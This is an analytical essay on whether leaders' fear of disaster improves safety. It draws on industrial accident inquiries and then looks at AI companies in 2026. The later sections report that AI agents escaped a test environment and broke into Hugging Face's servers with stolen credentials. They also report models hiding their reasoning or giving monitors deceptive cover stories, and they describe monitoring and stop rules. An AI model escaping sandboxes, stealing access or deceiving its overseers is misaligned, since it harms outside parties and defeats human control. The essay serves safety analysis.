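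The height of the site and the committee's existence are well established, but Hirai's personal role is less so. He died in 1986, and the story of his insistence became widely known only after 2011, largely through the recollections of a former subordinate. Tohoku Electric credits the committee's discussions, in which members agreed that about 15 metres would be enough. Both versions may be true, since Hirai, as a respected member, could have persuaded the committee. But recollections from four decades later, after the decision had turned out so well, are weak evidence that he did.

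Geography is another possible explanation. The coast near Onagawa had suffered disastrous tsunamis in 1896 and 1933, whereas the coast near Fukushima had no comparable recent disaster, so almost any company building at Onagawa might have been more cautious. Onagawa also had some luck. The earthquake lowered the ground by about a metre, leaving less than a metre between the site and the top of the tsunami. Water still got into the basement of one reactor building and disabled some of its backup equipment, but one of the plant's five outside power lines kept working.

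Even with these doubts, Onagawa is the clearest candidate in the accident literature for a case of an executive's belief leading to a physical safeguard. If the story is broadly right, Hirai believed the danger was several times larger than the official estimate and persuaded the company to pay for protection before there was proof that he was right. The site would have stayed just as high even if later managers had been complacent for 40 years, whereas maintenance and training depend on each new generation of managers to keep funding them.

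The Tokai No. 2 plant, further down the coast, shows that a company can get a similar result without an unusually far-sighted executive. In 2007 the local prefecture published a higher tsunami estimate, and the plant's owner responded by raising the wall around its seawater pumps to 6.1 metres. The work was almost complete when a tsunami of about 5.4 metres arrived in 2011. Water came through an unfinished section and stopped the cooling pump for one of the three emergency generators, which disabled that generator, but the other two kept the reactor cool.

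## What accident inquiries can prove about executives

Accident investigators can trace an executive's decision further than other researchers can, because they have the company's documents and the broken equipment. At Texas City, they could connect a manager's choice of a smaller flare line to the open stack that released the vapour.

In *Can we examine safety culture in accident investigations, or should we?* (2015), Strauch, of the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains that investigators test for causes by asking whether the accident would have happened without a particular event, and whether that event would have happened without a particular error. They then check whether the company acted against information it already had or plain evidence that a practice was unsafe.

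Strauch's examples include a 2009 subway collision in Washington, DC, that killed nine people. A faulty track circuit failed to detect a stopped train, so the automatic controls drove another train into it. About five years earlier, a similar fault had nearly caused a collision, and the transit authority had begun replacing its signalling equipment in stages. It had replaced the components at the accident site only two months before the collision, but the new ones still gave false information.

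The test works well for the circuit, because engineers know that a working one would have stopped the train. Nobody can say as confidently what a more worried chief executive would have done. They might have replaced everything within a year, or approved the same programme and received the same faulty components. Strauch makes the related point that other safeguards may keep an operation safe even if its managers are not committed to safety, so showing that they lacked commitment does not show that this caused an accident.

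An inquiry can prove that a decision contributed to one disaster. The claim that leadership commitment affects safety is about what usually happens, so researchers testing it also need to know about companies that had no disaster.

### Companies that nobody investigated

Suppose investigators study ten disasters and find production pressure behind all ten. The table gives invented counts for two industries of 1,000 companies each, one where production pressure is common and one where it is rare.

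| Industry | Companies | Had a disaster | Had no disaster | Share with a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure is common | Under pressure | 10 | 890 | 1.1% |
| Pressure is common | Not under pressure | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| Pressure is rare | Under pressure | 10 | 190 | 5% |
| Pressure is rare | Not under pressure | 0 | 800 | 0% |

Investigators see only the column of companies that had a disaster, which is identical for both industries. If production pressure had no effect, the chance that all ten disasters would happen at companies under pressure would be about 35% in the first industry and about one in 12 million in the second. The same ten inquiry reports could therefore be almost worthless or nearly conclusive as evidence that pressure matters, depending on how many of the companies that were never investigated were also under pressure.

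BP named fatigue as a root cause of the Texas City explosion, but workers were also tired at BP sites that had no major accident (Silbey 2009, *Taming Prometheus*). The control-room operator's lost sleep may still have contributed, since a common condition can make every refinery more dangerous, but fatigue can't explain why this refinery exploded and the others did not.

Accident inquiries do not show how many chief executives of safe companies also cut maintenance, overlooked warnings or took comfort in a good injury rate. The Baker panel took a small step towards such a figure by comparing five refineries, and the worst survey answers came from Toledo, not Texas City. Dien notes in *Accident investigation* that some specialists would go further and study everyday work instead of accidents.

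### Knowing how the story ends

In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told different groups that it had ended in different ways and asked how likely each ending had been. People rated the ending they had heard as more likely, and they thought the facts pointing towards it were more relevant. The effect remained even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know the ending.

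A senior executive at a large company may receive dozens of alarming reports a year, and most of them are not followed by a disaster. Investigators who read the old memos after an explosion can pick out the relevant warning because they already know what happened.

Silbey recounts that federal safety inspectors declared a Union Carbide chemical plant in Institute, West Virginia, to be in good working order. After an accident there in 1985, inspectors from the same agency called it "an accident waiting to happen" and cited hundreds of long-standing violations. The first inspection may have been careless, or the accident may have made the inspectors look harder and judge more severely. In either case, an executive who had read only the first report would have had little reason to worry.

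Documents dated before an accident give some protection against hindsight. The Texas City business plan listed a death as a key risk eight days before the explosion, so nobody could have invented that warning afterwards. But investigators still choose which documents to emphasise, and to judge the warning's significance, a reader would need to know how many other refineries' plans contained similar ones.

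Investigators' methods also affect what they find. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined eight investigation manuals. Every manual contained assumptions about how accidents happen, and the causes investigators identified reflected those assumptions. These causes then usually became the list of things to fix. Investigators who follow a manual that focuses on weak management will find it quite often, because months of searching would uncover some in most companies.

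"Poor culture" is a particularly convenient explanation for an accident. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015), on the Norwegian petroleum industry, warns that investigators who use it may stop looking for causes too early. It is also hard to refute. Strauch describes a ship that struck a highway bridge although its owner had exceeded the legal safety requirements and audits had found only minor faults. Investigators concluded that the good record had made the company complacent. That may be true, but they could say the same of any company that had an accident after a good record. Reiman and Rollenhagen point out more generally that people often explain an accident afterwards in a way that fits the theory they already held.

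### The survey and the blowout at Snorre A

On 28 November 2004, the Norwegian company Statoil lost control of a well beneath Snorre A, a floating platform in the North Sea. Researchers had surveyed the platform's safety culture the year before, so the survey can be compared directly with the accident inquiry.

The crew on the Snorre A platform was pulling pipe out of an old well to drill a new branch from it. The pipe acted like a piston and sucked gas up from the reservoir. According to Lindberg's *Blowout on Snorre A*, the sea around the platform "boiled" with gas, and at one point the concentration reached 60% of the level at which a spark could ignite it. Norway's petroleum safety regulator found 28 breaches of the regulations and said that only chance and favourable circumstances had prevented a major accident. It listed "inadequate management involvement" among the failures.

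*Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery* (Wackers and Coeckelbergh, 2008) traces the causes of the blowout to company decisions. In 1995, a cleaning tool had worn holes in the well's steel casing, and the operator at the time covered them with an inner pipe. The 2004 plan was to open a path to the gas reservoir and then remove part of that pipe. Planners changed the order of the steps at a late stage without thinking through the danger. They postponed a meeting about the risks to 19 November, but work began that day and the meeting never took place.

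Snorre A had also passed through three companies in about four years, along with the records of the well's history. When Norsk Hydro handed the platform over to Statoil, the two companies agreed to calculate the partners' revenues from the low operating costs Norsk Hydro had achieved, and Statoil would bear any later increase. Statoil's management accepted the platform without an independent review of its technical condition.

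The survey had not revealed such problems. In *Assessing safety culture*, Antonsen compared the survey's results with two investigations of the blowout. According to Strauch, workers believed before the accident that people followed procedures and reported incidents, but the investigation, a second survey and interviews all showed that they did so much less than the workers had believed. Antonsen suggests that the workers had become complacent and developed a blind spot.

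This is a reason to doubt surveys, since people may not notice habits that everyone around them shares. But this survey may have been more accurate than it looks. The respondents worked on the platform, and most of them could not have observed the onshore planning, during which 21 of the 28 breaches occurred. Conditions may also have worsened after the survey, because Statoil became the operator in 2003 and later replaced the drilling contractor.

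The blowout also shows how much the outcome can influence an inquiry's verdict. Company rules supported a full evacuation, but the platform manager kept 35 people on board and restored the main power, despite the risk of igniting the gas, to pump heavy mud into the well. The last attempt worked when the mud tanks were almost empty. The regulator's investigators praised the commitment of those who stayed. If the gas had exploded, they would probably have listed the same decision among the most serious failures.

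Statoil (now Equinor) explained the Snorre A blowout differently after a broader inquiry. Its first inquiry attributed the accident to poor planning and failures to appreciate the risk and follow company rules, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Human error cited for Snorre A gas leak*. Ten months later, a broader analysis found weaknesses in organisation and management, as Equinor's *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005) reports. The two accounts are compatible, but someone who read only the first would have learned almost nothing about executives.

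*‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) describes a similar clash in a second case, a Dutch air force helicopter squadron surveyed a few weeks before one of its helicopters hit a light post while taxiing. The 31 of 76 people who replied described a mature culture in which crews were free to use their own judgement, but investigators then blamed the accident on the crew's judgement. The investigators reported nothing about the example commanders set or how they rewarded safe behaviour, so the inquiry could not have shown whether leadership mattered.

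The title of the helicopter study claims too much. One accident cannot show that good survey results predict bad outcomes, especially when researchers chose the squadron because an accident had followed the survey. Snorre A and the squadron are good reasons not to treat a favourable survey as proof of safety, but they can't refute a comparison of 63 nuclear sites.

### Complexity, power and structure

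Some scholars think that inquiries that stop at leaders' attitudes miss the real cause. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however hard people try to prevent them. These systems are complex, so small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one step follows another too quickly for people to intervene. Operators often have to infer what is happening from indirect signals. Three Mile Island fits this description well, because a valve stuck, an indicator light was misleading, and many alarms went off in quick succession.

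Perrow thought the most important decision was whether to build such a system at all. A sincere chief executive who runs one carefully will reduce the number of failures but cannot foresee every combination of them. Perrow did not think all accidents were like this, and Texas City fits his theory less well because the danger of an open stack was familiar and a known device would have removed most of it.

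Silbey objects to talk of safety culture on political grounds. She argues that it treats an organisation as a group with shared values, when its members have conflicting interests and very unequal power. If an inquiry blames a damaged culture, responsibility often falls on the workers with the least authority, and the company can keep running a dangerous and profitable technology. Silbey found more than 2,250 articles mentioning safety culture between 2000 and 2007, compared with 570 in the decade before. She links this growth to the weakening of the regulators, unions, courts and insurers that once gave companies reasons to prevent harm.

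Silbey's criticism applies less to the best inquiries into executives. Both investigations of Texas City put responsibility on BP's board and senior managers, and Silbey herself credits the Baker panel with looking beyond individual workers. But her argument raises the question of who had the power to stop executives who did not care, which an inquiry into one company can easily neglect.

Andrew Hopkins, who analysed the managers' visit to the Deepwater Horizon, argues that an organisation's structure creates its culture. When engineers report to a local manager whose bonus depends on cost, their warnings conflict with that manager's interests, but they can insist on a repair if they report through a separate line to someone senior at head office. Hopkins therefore examines who answers to whom, and for what, before he examines what people believe. Reason (1997) similarly argues in *Managing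 the Risks of Organizational Accidents* that shared practices shape an organisation's culture more than shared values do.

Those who defend leadership as a cause can accept much of this. Executives choose the reporting lines, the bonuses and often the technology, so structure may be how their commitment takes effect. Defenders can also point to people who acted differently from others in similar positions, such as the BP refinery manager who refused to make the full budget cut, or the story of the engineer at Onagawa. If nearly all executives in an industry underestimate disasters, comparing companies will reveal little about the effect of leadership, even though better-informed leaders would make every company safer.

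That last reply is fair, but it makes the claim harder to test, since no pattern among companies could then count against it. Hopkins's version is easier to test. Researchers can see from an organisation chart whether engineers have their own reporting line to top management, and they could compare companies before and after that line changes.

### Alcoa under Paul O'Neill

Defenders of the leadership claim also cite successes, the best known being the aluminium producer Alcoa. Paul O'Neill, its chief executive from 1987 to 1999, told investors at the start that worker safety would be his first priority. By 2000, the rate of injuries that made workers miss a day of work had fallen from about 1.86 per 100 workers a year to about 0.2, and profits had risen several times over.

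Part of that fall would probably have happened under any leader. Across US private industry, the rate of injuries and illnesses with days away from work fell 40% between 1992 and 2000, from 3.0 to 1.8 per 100 full-time workers. Alcoa's rate fell by almost 90%, so the national trend cannot account for all of it. But the company also modernised equipment and bought and sold businesses in those years, and an employer can lower this rate by giving injured people lighter duties instead of time off.

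O'Neill changed Alcoa's rules as well as its message, requiring the head of each business unit to report any injury to him within a day, along with a plan to prevent another. In 1996, he dismissed a senior executive after learning that head office had not been told about workers overcome by fumes at a Mexican plant. The case is good evidence that a determined chief executive can change what managers do, and it is consistent with the trials in which supervisors received regular feedback. However, it doesn't separate the effect of O'Neill's concern from that of the reporting rule, and it mainly concerns personal safety.

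Alcoa is also famous because its safety effort worked. Tony Hayward made a similar promise at BP, which people now remember because the effort failed. Studying only successes has the same problem as studying only disasters, because it leaves out executives who made safety their priority and saw little improvement.

### The US naval reactor programme

Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the US Navy's reactor programme from the late 1940s until 1982. He interviewed officer candidates himself, controlled the design of the reactors and the training of their crews, and insisted on hearing about problems directly. He almost certainly took the danger seriously. In testimony to Congress in 1982, he called nuclear-powered ships a necessary evil and said he would sink them all.

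The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel called the nuclear navy's safety record exemplary and noted that its warships had travelled more than 128 million miles since 1953. One panel member, Admiral Frank Bowman, had led the navy's nuclear programme and was responsible for more than 100 reactors from 1996 to 2004. The navy's record is more relevant to process safety than Alcoa's. But US utilities ran about as many reactors as Bowman did over the same period and had no meltdown either, although Davis-Besse came close to a serious accident.

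The Navy's longer record is more impressive, but the Navy differed from a utility in many ways besides its leader. It did not have to sell electricity at a profit, it could choose its crews strictly, and it could spend heavily on reactors designed to survive combat. Secrecy also makes its near misses hard for outsiders to count. US nuclear weapons had never detonated by accident, but Silbey describes how political scientist Scott Sagan searched declassified files on them and found repeated close calls from which the military had learned little. Nobody has shown that the same is true of naval reactors, but Sagan's work is a reason not to infer good management from the absence of a disaster.

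The Navy also lost the nuclear submarine *Thresher* in 1963, with 129 people on board. Its inquiry concluded that a pipe had probably burst, letting in seawater, and that the reactor had then shut down, leaving the submarine without the power to surface. The Navy responded with SUBSAFE, a programme that requires documented proof that the parts keeping water out meet strict standards. It has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine.

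Rickover's programme kept its good record after he left, which suggests the record did not depend on his personal vigilance. An executive order in 1982 preserved the programme's wide authority and gave its director an eight-year term, much longer than managers stayed at Texas City. If Rickover's fear of an accident did make the reactors safer, much of the lasting effect probably came through the powers and rules his successors inherited.

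## What this implies for executives of AI companies

Some people say that an AI company will be safer if its chief executive fears the technology, and Admiral Rickover is close to the kind of leader they hope for. The strongest version of their claim is that a chief executive who believes AI could be catastrophic will fund safety work that earns nothing, accept delays, and listen when researchers bring bad news, while one who doubts the danger will do these things only as far as laws and customers demand. AI companies have no long accident record from which to calculate the risk, so the chief executive's judgement matters more than it would at an airline. The chief executive is also closer to the hazard. BP's chief executive could affect a relief valve in Texas only through many layers of managers, but the head of an AI company can order a halt to a training run, the long computation that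 produces a model.

This argument is reasonable, and some of the industrial evidence supports it. But most of that evidence concerns the later steps between a leader's belief and an accident, and the argument depends just as much on the first step.

### From belief to accident at an AI company

The first step is from what executives believe to what they decide. No large study of companies has measured what chief executives believe about disasters, and the inquiries found people who knew of a danger and didn't act on it, such as the TEPCO managers who had the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate. AI executives also have a reason to continue that refinery managers lack. If rivals are building the same technology, stopping may only give the lead to a more careless company.

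Suppose, to use invented figures, that delaying a model by a month would cost a company $500 million, and that its chief executive thinks the delay would remove a one in 1,000 chance of an accident that does $2 trillion of harm. The delay would then prevent $2 billion of expected harm, four times its cost. But a company worth $300 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss from the accident is at most $300 million, and its shareholders would be better off without the $500 million delay. Now suppose the chief executive also sees an 80% chance that a rival's model would cause the same accident anyway. The delay would then prevent only $400 million of expected harm, so waiting alone would not be worth the cost even to an executive who counts everyone's losses. Such an executive might sincerely fear AI and still release the model, or might try to persuade rivals to wait too.

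A chief executive can approve a budget for monitoring, but the heads of research teams decide whether to wait for a review or press for an exception. The trials with supervisors are encouraging because fairly modest feedback changed how crews worked. However, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, now do some of the work at AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes its pilot assessment of the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A leader's example may influence a researcher, but an agent's conduct depends on how people trained it and what access they gave it.

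The last step is whether safeguards prevent accidents. At Texas City, engineers knew that a flare would deal with escaping vapour, so BP only had to pay for one. By contrast, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that researchers have found no technical solution for controlling the most advanced AI models. Some people at these companies think the problem is fixable, while others want to stop training new models entirely. Until someone finds a solution, a committed AI executive gets less safety for the same money than BP could have, and the surest precaution is to hold off on new models, which is expensive.

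The table multiplies the correlations for the three steps, as in the earlier example of a simple linear chain. All the values are invented, and the table leaves out their signs.

| Invented case | Belief to decisions | Decisions to safeguards | Safeguards to accidents | Belief to accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate links | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Strong last link | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
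| Strong last link, weak first link | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| Strong first link | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 |

In the first row, multiplying the three links gives a correlation of 0.06 between belief and accidents (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3). Belief would then share less than half of 1% of its variance with accidents, and using it to guess which companies were in the worse half for accidents would give the right answer about 52% of the time. When the first link is weak, the correlation is smaller still, even though safeguards predict accidents almost perfectly. A researcher could therefore prove that good safeguards prevent accidents and still learn almost nothing about whether frightened chief executives make companies safer.

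A chief executive's belief may also affect safety directly, bypassing the intermediate steps in the chain, for example if the executive personally cancels dangerous projects. If this direct effect were 0.2, the total in the first row would rise to 0.26. When accidents are rare, a large effect can also produce only a tiny correlation. Suppose half of all companies have worried chief executives, who cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%. That halves the risk, but the correlation between worry and catastrophe in any one year is only about 0.04.

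For now, the best evidence about AI executives is what their companies do, because nobody is likely to measure the correlation between leadership commitment and safety outcomes at AI companies soon. Twelve companies published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit, and in a sample of that size a correlation has to be about 0.58 in size to be statistically significant. With five companies, it has to be about 0.88.

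### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

OpenAI gave up time and computing power for safety more than once in 2026. In July, it revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

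On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's risk rules.

OpenAI introduced new monitoring along with the pause. Automated tools alert safety, security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must stop the run immediately, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A run could therefore continue for up to an hour after the tools detect a problem. Still, the rule is close to INPO's principle that people must show an action is safe before they proceed, and staff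 can stop a run without first persuading an executive. OpenAI put the compute cost of the monitoring at 20% and did not pass it on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In the same weeks, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the security concerns. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

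The delay was short, since OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, but the company did hold back a product because its researchers objected. By contrast, BP's executives heard comparable warnings about Texas City and then asked for another budget cut.

By November, OpenAI had turned much of this into standing rules. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model also needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Such rules can outlast the alarm that produced them, much as the height of the Onagawa site outlasted Hirai, although a rule is easier to reverse than the height of a site.

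OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October is harder to interpret. The company said it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", after an investigation found that they had violated policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

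Outsiders can't tell which account is right. AI companies have secrets worth protecting, and a researcher with good motives can still break a reasonable rule. But the effect on the remaining staff may not depend on who is right. The three dismissed employees wrote that communications about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and ABC News reports no independent evidence either way. If employees now think they could lose their jobs for speaking frankly with an evaluator, OpenAI will hear about fewer problems, whatever its executives intended.

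### Anthropic and its outside evaluators

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been at least as open about the danger. In September 2026, he proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so they could check safety practices and report incidents. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage in which he committed Anthropic to doing so immediately.

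METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) as low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

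A good safety record is weak evidence of good management when little harm was possible. Operators at Davis-Besse had earlier made the same mistake as those at Three Mile Island, but it did no damage because the reactor was running at low power. If Anthropic's models have been safe mostly because they could not do much harm, its safeguards have not yet been tested on models that could.

METR later saw much more of Anthropic's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold the company had set. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the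 evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Executives have a good reason to withhold such information whether they fear a race or want to win it.

Anthropic's founders also have unusual power to act on their beliefs. Fortune reported in October 2026, citing the company's filing to go public, that a single share held through the seven co-founders' holding company carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except board elections. A separate trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. The founders' voting power strengthens the first link in the chain, because they can delay a model against other shareholders' wishes, but the same power would let them rush one. In the US records, companies led by founders or owners had more injuries, which gives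 no reason to assume that founder control makes a company safer.

Outside opinion of Anthropic is mixed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with taking bold stands at some sacrifice and with a relatively strong safety culture, but judges that culture inadequate. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's framework 34%, their highest score, which suggests that being ahead of other AI companies is not a demanding standard.

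### What employees think of their leaders

Many employees at both companies no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be safely released, according to the more than two dozen sources Mills spoke to. Researchers and other staff said they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how severe the risks are. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that it may hold back even when that puts it at a disadvantage. It also said it had delayed an early stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

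These complaints contrast with the executives' public statements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development as the most important thing the company had published in a while. Amodei wrote an essay about slowing the pace. Employees may think these statements are insincere, or they may see decisions that don't match them. They may also want more caution than any company could sustain on its own. A chief executive can publicly call the technology dangerous without persuading employees that management is committed to safety.

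Although two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, it is a very small sample for a survey, and worried people are probably more willing to talk to a reporter. Readers therefore can't tell from the article whether a tenth of the staff share these doubts or nine tenths. An AI company could find out by running an anonymous climate survey and publishing the results with the response rate. It would need to report results for managers and other staff separately, because an average could hide a gap like the one between managers and operators at BP's Toledo refinery.

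### Belief, commitment and other motives

Altman and Amodei both signed a statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If stated belief were enough, it should have had an effect well before August 2026, when OpenAI paused training after agents had broken into another company's servers. Browne's attitude to process safety at BP also changed after an accident. Those who credit leaders' beliefs could reply that earlier models were too weak to justify a pause, and that only executives who already feared the technology would have reacted so strongly to a break-in that killed nobody. The facts are consistent with either the break-in or the executives' existing beliefs being the main reason for the pause.

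Rivalry, reputation and practical limits could also explain some of this conduct. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman discussed a voluntary pause, possibly coordinated with rival companies, at a staff meeting in September. The meeting followed resignations, warnings from former researchers and the disclosures about escaped agents. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. A pause in training might have eased that shortage, although the report does not show that this was the motive.

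Some of what AI companies do about safety reflects legal requirements. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how its practices align with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice, which covers risk culture. The company says its older risk rules include practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Those practices are better evidence of commitment than those the law requires. Stelling and colleagues note that new laws increasingly treat safety frameworks as a way to hold companies accountable, so the existence of a framework is becoming weaker evidence of what the person who signed it believes.

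The table sorts the main cases by what they reveal.

| Conduct | What it shows | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's and Amodei's public warnings | Stated belief | Reputation, or a wish for rules that also bind rivals |
| OpenAI's two training pauses | Commitment, because they cost time | Public alarm, staff departures, a shortage of computing power |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Commitment and attention to bad news | Fear of customers' or officials' reactions to a model that oversteps its instructions |
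| Anthropic's access for METR | Commitment, as long as it lasts | Reputation, at a time when the company was going public |
| OpenAI's governance framework | Compliance with new legal requirements | A wish to influence how regulators read the rules |
| Dismissal of three researchers | Unclear on the public evidence | A real breach of confidentiality, or retaliation |

None of the cases in the table shows belief on its own. The best evidence of belief would be a precaution that required a real sacrifice and that a company took without legal pressure, a prior accident or publicity. Anthropic's decision to delay training for security may be an example, but the company has said too little about what it gave up. Commitment is easier to establish and may matter more for safety. Executives who withhold a model because they fear a scandal keep it from the public just as well as those who fear the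 model itself, but they may release it once the scandal fades. According to The Next Web, Andrew Freedman of the safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's August effort was genuine but said that whether it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify.

### What carries over from older industries

Safety work needs money in any industry. An AI company's safety team that cannot get enough computing power is like Texas City's training department, which lacked simulators. Cutting off a model's internet access during training is an engineering control, a type of measure that worked better than improved communication in Dyreborg and colleagues' review. It still works when the day is going badly or the supervisor is tired, and it works on agents that a speech about safety could not influence.

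AI companies should also give staff the authority to stop work. The refinery manager who thought BP's budget cut was unsafe had the standing to refuse part of it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule gives the staff on duty a similar power over a training run. But Stelling and colleagues found that the companies' frameworks mostly leave unclear who has the final say on larger decisions, such as whether to release a model or stop developing it. If an engineer has to find out who can halt a launch once an emergency has begun, it will probably be too late.

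Warnings can stall at any company, as the engineer's did before Three Mile Island. AI companies have plenty of people who want to give warnings, but those warnings may not reach someone with authority, and the people who give them may lose their jobs. The researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra succeeded, which is one good sign, though the October dismissals may have undone some of that progress. Hopkins's advice about separate reporting lines applies with little change to a safety researcher whose manager's bonus depends on a launch date.

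Executives also need to measure the right hazard. The AI counterpart of BP's falling injury rate might be a falling rate of rude, biased or mildly harmful answers to customers. Such answers are frequent and easy to count, but their rate is a poor guide to whether an agent can escape a test environment. It would be more useful to count attempts at unauthorised access, alarms that nobody cleared in time, and reviews that teams skipped or rushed.

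Even the right figures may mislead at an AI company, because the models can affect the measurements. The faulty gauge at Texas City could not learn to pass inspections, but a model might. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or produce a deceptive "cover story" for the people who monitor it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

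### Where the comparison is weaker

AI specialists still disagree about which disasters are likely and which precautions would work, whereas refinery engineers knew what an explosion was and roughly how to prevent one. OpenAI wants to adopt safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each new level of capability. An executive who insists on a safety case for every training run could therefore still receive documents that prove very little.

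AI companies also have few accidents to learn from, and their experience goes out of date quickly. A nuclear plant may run the same reactor for 40 years, so its inspection records can help predict how safely it will run next year. OpenAI, by contrast, shelved one version of a model in September and released a later version in November. The incidents of 2026 are valuable evidence, partly because they did limited damage, but they involved models that the companies are already replacing.

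The harm from an AI disaster would fall mainly on people outside the company. Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. Drilling crews and pilots share the danger with the people they protect, which gives them a motive for safety that is weaker at AI companies. The difference is one of degree, because the accidents at Texas City and Fukushima also harmed many people outside the company. But researchers in an office are far from most of the harm their models could do, and their ratings of safety climate may not reflect dangers to anyone else.

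AI companies also face weaker inspection than nuclear plants do. The NRC could shut down a plant, whereas the federal review of AI models is voluntary and its details are still unpublished, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Much of the checking therefore depends on evaluators whom the companies choose to let in. Gyges argues that METR cannot meaningfully check Anthropic because it has too few staff, its people have close social ties to AI companies' employees (which METR discloses), and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has.

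Gyges is right about authority, but too dismissive of what access can achieve without it. METR publicly contradicted part of Anthropic's case about its own monitoring, and INPO has influenced nuclear companies for decades without a regulator's legal powers. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an evaluator finds something that would force a company to give up a major product, which is the most important case and the one where Gyges's criticism is strongest.

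Some of the differences favor AI executives. They can apply a new safeguard to every training run at once, while BP had to repair its refineries pipe by pipe. Their companies are young and have not inherited worn-out equipment. Many of their employees understand the hazard, worry about it and could easily find work elsewhere, so an executive who ignores them risks losing the people the company needs most. The Next Web reports that OpenAI lost its head of ethics and several senior alignment researchers around the time of the August pause. If those departures helped cause the pause, employees supplied some of the pressure that regulators supply in other industries.

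### Safety culture and industry bodies

David Manheim, in *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023), doubts that AI developers can simply copy the safety culture of older industries. He points out that the field has no consensus on which risks to prioritise and no standard safety practices, and that changing an organisation's culture is difficult. The events of 2026 mostly support his view. People inside the leading companies disagree about whether to fix the most advanced models or stop training them, and OpenAI says its guidelines for safety cases are initial and that it expects them to change. Branch and Olson found that deliberate attempts to change a culture often fail even in nuclear power, where people largely agree about the hazard.

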